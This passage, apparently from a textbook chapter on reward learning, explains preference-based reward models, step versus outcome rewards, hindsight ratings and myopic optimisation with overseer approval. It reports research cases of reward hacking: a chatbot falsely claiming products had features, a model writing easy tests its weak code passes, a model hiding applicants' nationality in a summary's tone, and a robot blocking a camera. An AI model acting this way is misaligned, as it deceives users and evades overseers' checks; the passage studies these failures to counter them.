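Agreement among judges is also an imperfect measure of how much a difference matters. Suppose one robot grips a part so hard that it damages it, but the damage is hard to see, so only 60% of judges prefer the gentler robot. The formula gives a score difference of about 0.4. If 99% prefer a robot that moves a little more smoothly, the difference is about 4.6. The slightly smoother movement then counts for about eleven times as much as avoiding the damage.

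Pooling different people's answers causes a similar problem. If half the judges strongly prefer a fast robot and the other half a slow one, the program learns scores that don't depend on speed.

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave more consistent answers to them than to requests for scores. But preference reversals suggest that asking the question in another form might have produced a different order, and the program has no way to determine which order is right.

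The reward model can also be wrong about behaviour that the judges haven't seen. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. It then played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Collecting comparisons throughout training lets people correct such behaviour when it appears.

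### Scoring whole answers or single steps

Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, in a similar way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers. For mathematics problems, a program can instead check whether the final result is correct. Either way, the whole answer gets a single score, so the credit assignment problem remains.

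The alternative is to score each step of the reasoning. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that earlier studies found this worked substantially better because it shows more precisely where the model went wrong. But having people label every step is expensive, and in some fields it is unclear what makes an intermediate step correct. *VeriGate* (2026) adds that a trustworthy check of the final answer is hard to cheat, while a learned model that scores steps can be biased or exploited.

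Some researchers combine the two. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares mixtures of the form

R = λ × (share of correct steps) + (1 − λ) × (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0),

with λ at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A step counts as correct if it matches the expected calculation. Suppose one solution has nine of ten steps right but the wrong answer, while another reaches the right answer by an unusual method, so that only half its steps match. With λ = 0.9, the wrong solution scores higher, by 0.81 to 0.55. With λ = 0.5, the right one does, by 0.75 to 0.45. The order changes when λ is about 0.71, so the designer still has a number to justify.

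*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that step rewards are safe exactly when every behaviour that maximises their total also maximises the final outcome. Even a tie can violate this condition, because if step rewards rate a good action and a bad one equally, the agent may take either. Scoring each step in isolation can also violate it.

It may also be possible to learn step scores from whole-answer labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to label each step of a solution and then predict whether the final answer is correct. Only the final prediction earns a reward, but checking the steps carefully helps the model get it right. A fairly small model trained this way on 3,200 solutions performed well on a test of finding errors in reasoning. The method doesn't require step labels for training, but it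 improves the model's step labels only where they help to predict the outcome.

### Rating advice after its consequences

A score for a whole answer can still miss the answer's later effects. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) warns that people usually compare answers as soon as they read them, so training favours immediate approval over what they would endorse later.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy with chatbots that give shopping advice. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has three options. The chatbot can see all the products' features, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying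 $1,500 when $1,000 would have been enough gives 0.67.

During training, a larger language model played the customer and judged the chatbot. In one version, it compared two conversations immediately after deciding what to buy. In the other, it learned the simulated result before comparing them, such as whether the television had 8K resolution. With immediate ratings, one chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customer's true utility fell to −0.71. With hindsight ratings, the average rating was 0.41 and the true utility was 0.18.

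Liang and colleagues explain that an immediate rating depends on what the judge expects to happen, and the chatbot can influence that expectation by exaggerating. It can't influence the simulated result this way, because the simulation doesn't use what the chatbot told the customer. Even a less accurate simulation by the chatbot's own underlying model gave a positive utility of 0.12.

They then asked 200 people to shop with one of two trained chatbots. The participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their needs. Buyers could then keep or return the product, which measured regret.

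| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots got nearly the same immediate ratings, although one gave much worse advice. But people only tested the finished chatbots, and a language model always did the judging during training. The study therefore doesn't show how well training would work with hindsight ratings from people. People who bought nothing got no new information before their second rating, so that rating couldn't reflect a good purchase they had missed.

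The judge also has to look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that if a judge sees N further steps, the estimated difference between two policies is off by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9, the possible error is 9 with no further steps, about 1.1 with 20 and just under 0.1 with 43. The shopping task needs only one later fact. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that consequences with several stages would require more elaborate simulations.

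### Optimising one step with a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take almost the opposite approach. Their agent optimises only its next step, and an overseer's approval supplies the long-term view. In each state s, training favours the action a with the highest

r(s, a) + approval(s, a),

where r is the immediate reward and the approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. The approval plays the part of the long-term values on the 4×3 grid, but it comes from the overseer's judgement instead of a calculation.

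The method is meant to prevent cheating that takes several steps. In one test, a robot on a grid is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, but the robot can block the camera with a second box and then push both in. Each box earns 1 point and each step costs 0.01. If the honest route takes 10 steps and the cheating route takes 25, the honest route scores 0.9 and the cheating route 1.75, so an agent that maximises the sum cheats. The one-step agent has no reason to block the camera, because the overseer doesn't approve of that step and later rewards don't count.

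The other two tests use language models:

- A model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which its poor programs could pass. With one-step optimisation, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on separate, more thorough ones.
- A model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides from the summary alone. In the invented data, the correct decision always matched nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The one-step version didn't learn this.

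Both kinds of training used exactly the same rewards, so the difference came from how far ahead the agent optimised.

The method lowers measured reward, almost by definition. In the loan test, the one-step model reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, while ordinary training exceeded it. A lower score is fine when the extra points come from cheating, but the method also rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts thought was a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could usually detect and correct those systems' cheating.

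It also doesn't prevent cheating in a single step. The programming model could still write code that simply returns the expected answers to its tests, and a chatbot could still flatter its user.

A designer can let the agent optimise over a few steps instead of one. In the camera test, this helped when the overseer's approval was inaccurate, but optimising over more steps also made cheating more likely. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the difference between the two kinds of training and begins to test approval that a program learns.

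Farquhar and colleagues insist that approval must not depend on the actual outcome. In another version of the loan test, they based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from the summary. The hidden signals returned because they helped the copy decide "correctly". They therefore argue that the hindsight ratings of Liang and colleagues could reduce flattery but encourage cheating over several steps.

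Which method is safer depends partly on whether the outcome measures success well. In the shopping test, the chatbot can mislead the customer about a television's resolution but can't change the resolution, so waiting for the result helps. In the loan test, discrimination counts as correct in the data, so a judge who waited for the result would have approved of it.
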